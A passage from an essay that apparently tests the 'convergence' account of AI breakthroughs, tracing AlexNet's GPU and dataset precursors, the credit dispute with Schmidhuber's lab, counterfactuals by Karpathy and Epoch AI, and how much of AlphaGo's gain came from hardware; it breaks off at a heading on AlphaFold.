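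AlexNet had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a model sold for computer games, each with 3 gigabytes of memory. The network did not fit on one card, so he put half on each. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times.

The other leading teams used hand-designed formulas to describe small patches of a picture by their edges and colors, and trained only a fairly simple classifier on the results, while AlexNet took in raw pixels. The AlexNet team also changed the usual training recipe, and ranked a simpler formula for a neuron's output as the most important change. Most networks passed the sum of a neuron's inputs through an S-shaped curve called tanh. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum as it is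 and turns a negative one into zero. In a test on a small network, ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than tanh. To stop the network from memorizing its examples, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the pictures, and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step.

### Networks on GPUs before 2012

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, traces the training of convolutional networks on GPUs to a 2006 paper by Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard on reading documents. The GPU made their small networks four times faster, according to *2011*, a 2021 history by Jürgen Schmidhuber that is mainly about the part played by his own lab at IDSIA, an institute in Lugano, Switzerland. A plain, non-convolutional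 network had already run 20 times faster on a GPU in 2004.

Programming these early versions was hard because, until 2007, programmers had to express any GPU calculation as a series of graphics operations, as Schmidhuber's group recalled in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). CUDA removed that obstacle, and several groups then published GPU versions of convolutional networks. Daniel Strigl and two coauthors got speedups of between 2 and 24 times in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke, in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, made training about a hundred times faster, and said that this opened the way to training on large sets of high-resolution natural images, as AlexNet later did.

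Raschka's list also includes Rafael Uetz and Sven Behnke's 2009 paper *Large-scale object recognition with CUDA-accelerated hierarchical neural networks*, whose title names all three ingredients. ImageNet appeared the same year, and its contest began a year later. These groups had the method and the hardware but not yet a labeled photograph collection on ImageNet's scale. Their software was also less flexible than later software because, as Raschka notes, it did not let a program adjust the weights after each image.

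Hsu writes that by the late 2000s, Hinton's students at Toronto were using GPUs to train networks for both speech and images, and that their first successes came in speech. If they had enough recordings to train on, the three ingredients met in speech recognition before they met in vision. Hsu argues that AlexNet became the landmark anyway because success with images, coming after success with speech, suggested that deep learning was a general method.

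### The Swiss network

The closest precursor came from Schmidhuber's lab in February 2011. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues describe a deep convolutional network that learned directly from labeled examples on a GPU in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Schmidhuber puts the GPU speedup at 60 times and calls the network DanNet, after lead author Dan Cireşan. It had the lowest published error rates on three standard tests: 0.35 percent on handwritten digits (MNIST), 2.53 percent on photographs of toys (NORB) and 19.51 percent on tiny color photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10).

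Schmidhuber counts four contest wins for the network before AlexNet's. In May 2011 it won a contest in reading Chinese handwriting. In August 2011 it won a traffic sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56 percent, compared with 1.16 percent for people. The next-best entry, a neural network from LeCun's team, had about three times the winner's error rate. In 2012 the network won a contest in dividing images into regions (Schmidhuber gives both March and May as the date), and in September of that year it won one in detecting objects in large medical images. Two of the four wins therefore came in 2012, though Hsu dates them all to 2011.

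In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported a stronger version in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. It averages the answers of several networks, as AlexNet's entries later did. The table compares some of its results with AlexNet's. The AlexNet figures are for the 2010 contest's test pictures. The organizers had published the answers for these, so the team could compare its network with earlier methods on the same test.

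| Test | Training images | Categories | Best earlier error | Neural network's error | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Cireşan and colleagues) | 50,000 | 10 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% |
| Chinese characters (Cireşan and colleagues) | 938,679 | 3,755 | 10.0% | 6.5% | 35% |
| ImageNet, one guess (AlexNet) | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 45.7% | 37.5% | 18% |
| ImageNet, five guesses (AlexNet) | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 25.7% | 17.0% | 34% |

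Judged on one guess, as in the Swiss tests, AlexNet removed a smaller share of the previous best method's errors than the Swiss network did on either test. The comparison is rough, because the CIFAR-10 figure is an average over eight networks. A single network had an error rate of about 15.9 percent and so removed only 14 percent of the errors. Removing a third of the errors may also be much harder on one test than on another. Still, neural networks were beating older methods by wide margins before September 2012, and anyone who followed the smaller contests could have seen this.

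### What the precursors were missing

Collections of labeled photographs grew quickly in the years before ImageNet. Caltech 101, from 2004, had 101 categories, and researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 pictures of each. PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that began in 2005 and served as the model for ImageNet's contest, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories by 2010. The first ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 pictures, including those for testing, in 1,000 categories. TinyImages, from 2008, was much larger, with 80 million pictures from the web, but each measured only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had checked the labels, so many were wrong.

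The Chinese character dataset is evidence against the idea that earlier networks simply lacked enough images. Cireşan's group had 938,679 images, more than three quarters as many as AlexNet, and nearly four times as many categories. But the characters lacked the variety and detail of photographs. The network received each character as 48 by 48 gray pixels, while AlexNet received 65 times as many numbers per picture. Photographs of dogs also vary in angle, lighting and how much of the dog is visible. The missing ingredient was therefore a large set of varied, correctly labeled photographs.

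The Swiss group does not seem to have lacked compute. Its GPU code took 3.4 hours for one pass through the Chinese characters, so the group could train a network in a few days instead of the more than a year needed without GPUs. The ImageNet pictures had been available for the contest since 2010, yet Schmidhuber's lab is not among the 21 teams that Russakovsky and colleagues list for the first three contests. The lab may have had good reasons not to enter, but judging by the record, it had all three ingredients available in 2011 and used them on other problems.

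The type of neuron may have been one obstacle. Cireşan's networks used the tanh curve, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using tanh neurons. If the sixfold speed difference in their small test carried over, training AlexNet once would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. A team could have managed one such run, but Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network for about a year. Schmidhuber replies that ReLUs and dropout helped but that nobody needed them to win vision contests, and his lab's results support this for the smaller tests.

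Researchers had also used GPUs on ImageNet without a neural network. In the 2011 ImageNet contest, a University of Amsterdam team used a GPU to train a conventional classifier and won the task of marking where an object is in a picture. So by 2012, GPUs had already been used with convolutional networks and with ImageNet, and AlexNet combined all three.

In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that Li's group supplied "the essential missing ingredient", a labeled dataset large enough to show what neural networks could do. In the original 2012 text, they instead emphasized that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory of the GPUs then available and by how long they were willing to train it. They added that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve the results without further work.

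Their experiments fit the 2012 version better, at least for the next step after AlexNet. Training first on all 15 million ImageNet pictures, more than twelve times as many, and adding a layer cut a single network's top-5 error from 18.2 to 16.6 percent. Spreading the network over two GPUs, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, cut the error by 1.2 points. Roughly doubling the filters therefore helped nearly as much as the extra data and the extra layer together. Photographs may have been the main limit until 2010, but by 2012 compute was at least as scarce for a team that already had ImageNet.

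### How large the jump was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump as a discontinuity, meaning the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that arrived at once. The winning error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points in 2012, to 16.4 percent. At 2.4 points a year, the 2012 drop equals 3.9 years of progress, so about 3 years' worth came early.

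But cutting the error from 50 percent to 49 is easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation on two other scales. AlexNet's jump equaled 4 years of earlier progress on the logarithm of the error, where every halving counts the same, and 6 years on one divided by the error. On all three scales, the jump was smaller than the ten years that AI Impacts tested for.

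The weak point is the earlier rate, which comes from only two contests. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the trend before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous." The simplest version of the calculation gives 3 years, but it would give more than 6 if the 2011 winner had scored one point worse, and a year and a half if it had scored one point better. The organizers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the winners of different years did not face quite the same task.

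Using only the 2010 test pictures avoids that problem. The best error on them was 28.2 percent in 2010. A method published in 2011 lowered it to 25.7 percent, and AlexNet lowered it to 17.0 percent. With these figures, the same three calculations put AlexNet about 2.5, 3.5 and 5 years ahead of the trend, slightly less than AI Impacts found. Either way, AlexNet was several years ahead, although the trend itself is not well known.

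The winning error kept falling after 2012, to 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 in 2014 and 3.57 in 2015. The drop from the previous year's error was 9 percent in 2011, 36 percent in 2012 with AlexNet, 29 percent in 2013, 43 percent in 2014 and 47 percent in 2015. AlexNet was therefore the first of four large annual improvements rather than a single jump, and by this measure those in 2014 and 2015 were larger. A calculation that counts only the years saved in 2012 leaves out the faster progress that followed.

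### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber claims that his lab's network, DanNet, set off the change to deep convolutional networks, not AlexNet. He describes the two networks as similar, says that DanNet was the first pure deep convolutional network to win computer vision contests, and complains that the Toronto paper did not cite the original sources for ReLUs and dropout. In his view, the only important task left at the time was to speed up known techniques with GPUs, which his lab had done. The dates support his order of events. The Toronto paper does cite Cireşan's networks from Schmidhuber's lab, and it describes its own two-GPU arrangement as somewhat similar to one of them.

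Schmidhuber's claim to have come first is stronger than his claim to have caused what followed. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he himself writes that convolutional networks of this kind on GPUs are "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense," because the ideas were older. If so, credit depends largely on who persuaded other researchers, and the evidence on that question favors AlexNet.

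Part of that evidence is AlexNet's lead of about ten points over its rivals in 2012. The second to fourth teams had error rates within one point of each other, at 26.2, 27.0 and 27.1 percent, and the runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. According to an analysis by ImageNet, AlexNet also beat the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, so a few easy categories cannot explain the win.

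The choice of test mattered at least as much. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had doubted that neural networks could compete with hand-designed systems. Before 2012 he told Hinton that neural networks would convince the field only with results on the real-world datasets it used. Vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10, two of the tests on which the Swiss network did best, as toy problems.

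At the contest workshop in Florence in October 2012, the Toronto team's 25-minute talk was scheduled last, followed by half an hour of discussion (ImageNet, 2012). Malik, who was there, recalls that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about what the result meant. Some wondered whether it would carry over to other tasks, such as finding every object in a scene, and whether other groups could reproduce it. LeCun, who was also present, called it a turning point.

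According to Malik, skeptics and believers then went back to their laboratories to check, and the answer was clear within a year or two. Other researchers adapted AlexNet's design to detect objects and got the best results on PASCAL VOC. The 2013 ImageNet contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. At least four of them matched or beat AlexNet's 16.4 percent. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used such networks. The Toronto team had made its GPU code public, which helped.

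In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) offer a reason why one contest could change a whole field so quickly. They argue that from the late 1980s, after a collapse in funding, the US government pushed AI researchers to compare their programs by accuracy on shared tests. By 2012, a better score on an accepted test was enough, and the field had little need to debate whether neural networks gave any insight into vision. Schmidhuber's lab also had better scores, but on tests that mattered less to the people it needed to convince.

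### What near-simultaneous work shows

Within a few years of CUDA's release, at least four groups were running convolutional networks on GPUs: Behnke's, Strigl's, Schmidhuber's and Hinton's. This is what we would expect if slow, awkward hardware had been holding back a known method, and it supports Hsu's judgment that the time was ripe. Koch and Peterson similarly attribute the rise of deep learning to large datasets and better computing technology, not to any major intellectual advance.

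The four groups were not independent, though. They all built on Fukushima's and LeCun's design and shared a programming tool, and the later groups read the earlier ones' papers. This makes them weaker evidence than four groups that arrived separately.

Few people combined the three ingredients even when all were available. Fifteen teams entered the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, and Russakovsky and colleagues date the arrival of large deep networks to 2012, when one team out of six entered one. If AlexNet had been an obvious next step for anyone with a GPU and the contest data, more than one team should have tried something like it by then. Hinton, Sutskever and Krizhevsky also had an unusual belief, which is not one of the three ingredients, that a much larger network would work well on a much larger dataset.

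The record suggests that the three ingredients came together gradually. Convolutional networks first ran on GPUs in 2006, became practical on them around 2009 and 2010, won contests in 2011, handled almost a million images by early 2012 and won the ImageNet contest that autumn. Hindsight may make this progress look steadier than it was, because people now read the 2006 to 2010 papers mostly as forerunners of AlexNet. But people noticed the Swiss network at the time. It had beaten human test subjects at reading traffic signs, and *The New York Times* had mentioned the result, before AlexNet was known.

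## Could the same result have been reached years earlier?

The precursors show that AlexNet could have come slightly sooner, since other groups were within a year of it. But convergence stories imply that the result had to wait for compute, data and method together, because each limited progress and researchers who improved only one would have gained little. In 2022, Karpathy came close to rerunning history with one input changed, though with a much smaller network.

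### A 1989 network on a laptop

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a convolutional network to read digits from US mail. The network had about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 weights. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 grayscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. In March 2022 Karpathy rewrote the network with modern software and trained it on a MacBook Air in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

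The original network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 82. He could not reproduce the network exactly because the 1989 paper omits some details. He also believed that the original digits no longer existed, so he substituted shrunken images from MNIST, a larger and later collection.

He then improved the training recipe and left the digits and the size of the network alone:

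- He replaced the formula that scores the network's answers during training with the one now standard for choosing among categories. The network learned its training digits perfectly, but its test errors rose from 82 to 87.
- He switched to AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, and the errors fell to 72.
- He shifted the training digits by up to one pixel in each direction, which gave the network more varied examples, and raised the number of passes from 23 to 60. The errors fell to 43.
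- He added dropout, replaced the tanh neurons with ReLUs and trained for 80 passes, which left 32 errors.

ReLUs made little difference by themselves, although the AlexNet team had ranked them as its most important change. Shifting the training images by one pixel helped most. Karpathy did not see this technique in the 1989 paper, but it needs no modern hardware. Training for 60 passes would have taken about eight days on the Sun workstation.

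### Better methods, more data, or both

Karpathy also trained the network on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many, with the old recipe and with the new one. The table gives the errors on the 2,007 test digits.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe | 82 | 54 |
| Modern recipe | 32 | 24 |

Modern methods alone left 39 percent of the errors, and more data alone left 66 percent. If the two gains multiplied exactly, both together would leave 26 percent, or about 21 errors, and the actual count was 24. Chance can easily move a count that small by five in either direction, so 24 is consistent with exact multiplication.

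Better methods alone removed 50 of the 58 errors that methods and data removed together. If both had been strictly necessary, either one alone would have done almost nothing, and the two together would have left far fewer than 21 errors. A laboratory that got the methods in one decade and the data in the next would have seen two ordinary improvements, not a sudden advance when the data arrived.

The slight shortfall from 21 to 24, if it is real, may arise because shifting the digits creates new examples and so partly substitutes for a larger dataset. Larger shortfalls are possible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several improvements to language models separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the combination saved only 7.9-fold. That experiment combined methods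 with other methods rather than with data, but it shows that multiplying separate gains can overestimate the combined gain.

The original digits probably survive. Stanford hosts a set with the same split of 7,291 training and 2,007 test digits, which it credits to the neural network group at AT&T, LeCun's employer at the time. According to a note with another copy at Florida State University, the digits were deslanted, so they may not match the 1989 images exactly.

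The original USPS test digits are harder to read than Karpathy's substitute. Chaaban and Scheessele (2007), in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, had four students read the 2,007 test digits, and the students got 2.37 percent wrong on average, or about 48 digits. If modern methods had cut the original 102 errors by the same proportion as in Karpathy's test, 40 would remain, fewer than the students made. An earlier study put the human error rate at 1.51 percent, or about 30 digits, though Chaaban and Scheessele attribute that figure to flaws in the study's design.

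Some of the 1989 errors also came from flaws in the data. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a companion paper by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, traces about half of a similar network's errors to software that had separated the digits badly, and another quarter to wrong labels. Better methods would therefore probably have helped less on real envelopes than on MNIST. Karpathy also judged each change by its score on the same test digits, which tends to make the final recipe look better than it is.

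### The compute in the comparison

The runs in the table differ in compute as well as in method and data. The original network trained on about 168,000 digits, counting repeats. The modern recipe on the small dataset used 583,000, which Karpathy estimates would have lengthened the 1989 training from three days to almost twelve. With the old recipe and 50,000 digits, he trained for 100 passes, or 5 million digits. That is 30 times the original amount and would have taken about three months on the Sun.

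Training longer on the original 7,291 digits did not help much, so the extra data deserve credit for the improvement. But a laboratory in 1989 would have needed more compute as well as more labeled digits to get that improvement. Karpathy concludes that more data would have been an effective way to improve the system without increasing the time it takes to read a digit. That is correct for the finished network, but it leaves out the three months of training.

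After reaching 32 errors, Karpathy was running out of easy ideas. He thinks further progress would have needed a larger network, so a time traveler to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. He did not train a larger network to test this, but simple arithmetic supports him. AlexNet had 60 million weights and used each of them at least once for every picture, while the 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiplications per digit. AlexNet also saw about 108 million pictures, counting repeats. Training it therefore took at least 600,000 times as much calculation, which would have kept the Sun workstation busy for about 5,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster would still have needed five years. Computers in 1989 were therefore too slow to train anything like AlexNet, however good the method and however many labeled photographs were available.

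The answer changes if the team has later methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that better methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, a 44-fold saving equals about 11 years of hardware progress. A team with AlexNet's budget and 2019 methods would then have had enough compute around 2001.

That date is probably too early, because it assumes that researchers could already use graphics chips (GPUs) for general calculation, which CUDA made practical only from about 2007. Schmidhuber's lab found its GPU code 60 times faster than ordinary processors, so a team without GPUs would have lost everything it gained from the better methods. A more realistic date is 2007 or soon after, when Li had just begun to build ImageNet. For a team that somehow knew the best methods, the main limit would have been compute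 until about then and labeled photographs afterward.

### A GPT-4 on the chips of 2012

Epoch AI tested a more extreme counterfactual by using a simulator of large training runs to estimate the biggest run possible on the GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet. The simulator models how fast the cards calculate and how fast they exchange data. The speed of data exchange limits how many cards can usefully work on one network. Epoch AI allowed three months of training and required the cards to stay above 80 percent of their peak efficiency.

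By one estimate, a training run in 2012 could have used 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The run would have needed 16 million graphics cards. At about $300 each, they would have cost around $5 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about $400 million for the GPUs that trained GPT-4. The run would have trained 1,024 copies of the network on different examples, with each copy cut into 32 stages and each stage spread over 512 cards, whereas the AlexNet team split its whole network over two cards.

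Epoch AI deliberately ignored cost, and it guessed some specifications of the card and its connections. The $5 billion covers only the GPUs, not the computers around them, the buildings or the electricity. The calculation also considers only hardware. Raw text may have been the smallest obstacle, because Google had collected 1.8 trillion words and word fragments for its translation system years before. But the transformer was five years away, and nobody had trained a model on anywhere near that many chips. Nor did anyone have a reason to spend the money. A program trained on two cards worth about $600 had just won a photo-labeling contest, but that gave investors no evidence that a language model would repay an investment eight million times as large.

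The calculation shows that whether the hardware was ready in 2012 depends on the budget. It was ready for a team that could spend $5 billion and knew exactly what to build, while the hardware a graduate student could afford was just about ready for AlexNet.

### Why capable hardware stayed idle

gwern has the fullest explanation of why nobody used the hardware sooner. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive demonstrations on supercomputers well before 2012, but they needed good results to pay for the trials that would have produced them.

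In gwern's account, competition made the problem worse. When compute and data are scarce, a researcher gets better results by building human knowledge into a program than by letting a general network learn everything. Such programs gain the least from extra compute, but nobody can see this until the extra compute exists. General networks therefore lost the early comparisons and attracted little research, which made them look even worse. Hardware got cheaper, but few people took projections about it seriously. This "epistemic trap" ended when one GPU was enough to run experiments and set records. If researchers had known the techniques from the start, gwern argues, capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s.

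AlexNet allows a rough estimate of how long such a trap could last. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, and a full training run took five to six days, so he had time for about 65 full runs. If the search for a working recipe costs 65 times as much as the final run, and compute per dollar doubles every two years, the final run becomes affordable about 12 years before the search does. The gap could be shorter, because Krizhevsky could test ideas on smaller networks, or longer, because the estimate leaves out the failures of everyone who had tried before him.

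Karpathy's rebuild of the 1989 network shows how hindsight can mislead. He also made a miniature vision transformer, a newer design with less knowledge about images built in, and gave it about as many weights and calculations as the 1989 network. It could not match the older design. Someone who had thought of the vision transformer in 1989 would have seen it do worse and reasonably dropped it. LeCun's group, by contrast, judged their own network's results to be state of the art for handwritten digits. They also believed that a network could handle new examples well only if its design contained some knowledge of the problem, which was good advice for the machines they had.

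Experiments on language models support part of the argument. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for text, at several small sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the compute budgets of 2023, the LSTM would need hundreds of times as much. Gundlach and colleagues conclude, as gwern does, that an important improvement may look modest until someone tests it at large scale. They acknowledge that more careful tuning of the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

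Other improvements show up in small tests. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million weights with and without several techniques. Sparse attention, which saves work by comparing each word with only some of the others, nearly doubled the compute needed for the smaller model and left it about the same for the larger one. Layer normalization and rotary embeddings helped at both sizes, and helped the smaller model more. The one-pixel shift also worked at small scale, on a network with fewer than 10,000 weights. The trap could have hidden some methods for decades, but it does not explain why others went untried.

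*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett, estimates the compute used in the published experiments behind each of 36 innovations in two leading open language models. About half of the innovations took no more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments that introduced the transformer ran on one machine with eight GPUs. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound because they cover only reported experiments and omit failed runs. The expense of failed runs is the subject of gwern's argument, so these low estimates cannot settle whether it is wrong.

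### AlexNet as final assembly

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy describes the same history without a trap, calling AlexNet the "final assembly" of parts that other people had made. Those parts included larger hard drives, faster chips, and ImageNet, whose creators found candidate pictures with Google Image Search and had Mechanical Turk workers check them. Karpathy calls such small improvements the "dark matter" of progress, because famous results depend on them and histories rarely mention them. He sees tens of thousands of small discoveries in the story rather than one big one. A reader compared this to the work of James Watt, who struggled to make his steam engine reliable until John Wilkinson's technique for boring cannon gave him cylinders that fit the piston closely.

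LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, agrees that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in neural networks. Gwern agrees too, and thinks that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s or introducing convolution in the 1970s would have changed little. Researchers introduced residual connections, which let signals skip layers, in the 1980s, but nothing came of them until others reinvented them in 2015. Both gwern and Karpathy therefore give compute a larger role than the standard convergence story does, and neither thinks the field was missing one brilliant idea.

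The two views imply different things about sudden jumps. If infrastructure sets the limit and researchers work close to it, results should arrive soon after the last piece of infrastructure they need. Progress would be about as smooth as improvements in infrastructure, and any jump would be small. If gwern is right, results arrive years after the hardware allows them, and a long period of catching up follows.

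Progress after 2012 looks more like catching up. The winning error on ImageNet fell by 29 to 47 percent in each of the next three years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, while Barnett estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the increase therefore came from spending more, and laboratories could raise their spending that quickly only because they had been buying a tiny fraction of the compute they could afford. Karpathy could fairly reply that the extra chips weren't usable until engineers learned how to train one network on thousands of them.

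His account better explains the years before CUDA and ImageNet existed, when a team with a good method would have lacked the means to show it. A trap isn't needed to explain that delay. gwern's explanation fits better for the few years between ImageNet's release in 2009 and AlexNet.

### What the counterfactuals borrow

In all of these counterfactuals, people in the past know something they did not know at the time. Karpathy tried a handful of techniques and most of them worked, because 33 years of research had already discarded the ones that did not. His drop from 82 errors to 32 shows how much those techniques help, but little about how hard they were to find. Epoch AI's hypothetical 2012 laboratory already knows that an enormous language model will be useful, and the team that matches AlexNet years early already knows research published in 2019.

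Gwern's argument relies on hindsight in a way that is harder to notice. Gwern considers the poor early results of neural networks misleading because we now know that the networks improve with scale. In 1995, supporters of any neglected approach could have said that theirs only needed more compute. Some of those approaches would have stayed poor at any size, but nobody writes their history, so we cannot tell how often such a claim is right. By Gwern's own account, the believers in neural networks had no compelling arguments at the time. The argument comes from *2019 News*, a newsletter in which Gwern names scaling as the theme of that year.

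Gwern's conclusion that neural networks could not have triumphed in the 1970s still holds, since even the computers of 1989 were far too slow for anything like AlexNet. The claim that capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s is less secure, because it describes a world in which nobody has to discover anything. Researchers did have to make those discoveries, so the advance of 2012 was still sudden for those who lived through it, even if progress would have been smooth in the imagined world.

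Karpathy's network could help to measure how much trial and error a discovery takes. Someone could collect the techniques that researchers proposed in the early 1990s, including the forgotten ones, and try them in random order and combination until the errors fell from 82 to 32. The number of attempts would roughly measure the search that these counterfactuals skip by starting with techniques already known to work. At 90 seconds each, a laptop could make 10,000 attempts in about ten days.

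## Do AlphaGo, AlphaFold and language models fit the convergence story better?

AlexNet is hard to compare with a trend because only two ImageNet contests came before it. Later breakthroughs have better records. Go programs had played one another and human experts for decades before AlphaGo, and protein researchers had run a prediction contest every two years since 1994. To guard against selection effects, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, prefers contests to retrospective analyses and prefers problems identified early to those chosen after they had shown progress. AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the language models are still famous successes, but earlier results can show how far each system departed from previous progress.

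### AlphaGo and the programs before it

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. The usual story is that deep neural networks, a large store of human games and Google's computers together produced a win that many experts had expected to take another decade. Google's announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), also mentions computing capacity on demand and new open-source software that spreads a calculation over many processors.

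Searching ahead works well in chess, but Go is much larger. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone and a search rule by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári showed how to search such a large game, using a method now called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays many games from the resulting position to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and counts the wins. It then simulates more games for moves that have done well, while still trying neglected ones.

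Programs then improved quickly. One rough measure is the handicap, the number of free moves a program received at the start of a game it won against a professional.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Free moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | 4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 0 |

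Between 2008 and 2013 the handicap fell by a little over one stone a year. Grace found a rate of about one stone a year over the three decades to 2013, and attributed roughly half of it to better hardware. Extending the 2008–2013 trend gives an even game with a professional in late 2016, so by this measure AlphaGo was about a year early. But these are single games against different people, and the table stops at even games, so we can't tell from it whether a program that won without a handicap was strong enough to give its opponent stones.

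AlphaGo's other main part was a neural network that predicts which move an expert would play. It treats the board as a 19-by-19 image and, like AlexNet, is a convolutional network. Silver and colleagues report that it predicted the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time, against 44.4 percent for the best result from other research groups. But some of AlphaGo's developers had already published a network in December 2014 that was right 55 percent of the time, so most of that gain was about a year old when AlphaGo appeared. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, worked on both networks.

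Rivals were using such networks too. Facebook's program darkforest rose two or three amateur ranks within a few months, to a solid 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server. A new version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly played at about 7 dan there in January 2016. Computer Go's progress on KGS had slowed in the years before, but it was speeding up again when DeepMind announced its result.

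DeepMind's largest contribution was to combine neural networks with search. Silver and colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from KGS, then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. Without search, the improved copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network without search had won 11 percent. The team then trained a second kind of network to estimate the winner from a position. During a game, AlphaGo's search used the original network to pick moves worth examining, and scored each resulting position by averaging the second network's estimate with the outcome of a fast simulated game.

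The human games were not enough to train the second network. Neighboring positions in a game differ by one stone and have the same winner, so the network memorized the games. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. When the team instead trained it on one position from each of 30 million new games played by AlphaGo's networks, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. In effect, the developers used compute to make the data they were missing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned entirely from its own games, starting from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The human games were therefore convenient for AlphaGo but not necessary.

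### How much of AlphaGo's gain came from hardware

Go researchers measure strength on the Elo scale, which turns winning percentages into rating points. A player rated D points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A player rated 230 points higher than an opponent wins 79 percent of their games, and Silver and colleagues equate this gap roughly with one amateur rank. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors. It won 77 percent of its games against a version on one machine with 8 GPUs and 48 processors, a gap of about 210 rating points. So 22 times as many GPUs added slightly less than one amateur rank, or about 47 points for each doubling. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) concludes from DeepMind's tests that exponential growth in hardware gives at most linear growth in rating, and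 that doing better takes new algorithms.

Hardware still mattered over a wide enough range. The smallest configurations DeepMind tested rated around 2,200, an amateur level, and the largest, with 280 GPUs, rated well over 3,000, a professional level. If nobody had tried this method until ten years later, it might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single project on cheaper machines, and it would have looked like a much larger breakthrough.

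The rest of the gain can be estimated from handicap games. The single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four free moves and still won 77 percent of the time. Four free moves are worth about four ranks, and winning 77 percent adds almost one more, so AlphaGo was about five ranks stronger. The larger version was nearly one rank stronger still. If programs gained one rank a year, AlphaGo was five or six years ahead of the commercial programs it played.

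That estimate is probably too high as a measure of the new method. All the programs had five seconds per move, but nobody ran the older ones on hardware comparable to AlphaGo's. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two people had built each of the leading rivals. The comparison also leaves out darkforest and the new Zen, which had already closed part of the gap. Even so, AlphaGo was a real jump of perhaps a few years, made by a company that put far more effort into Go than anyone had before. It fits the convergence story because it combined a search method from 2006 with networks from 2014 on large machines. But its data were replaceable, and much of the suddenness came from the size of the effort.

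### AlphaFold and the protein contest

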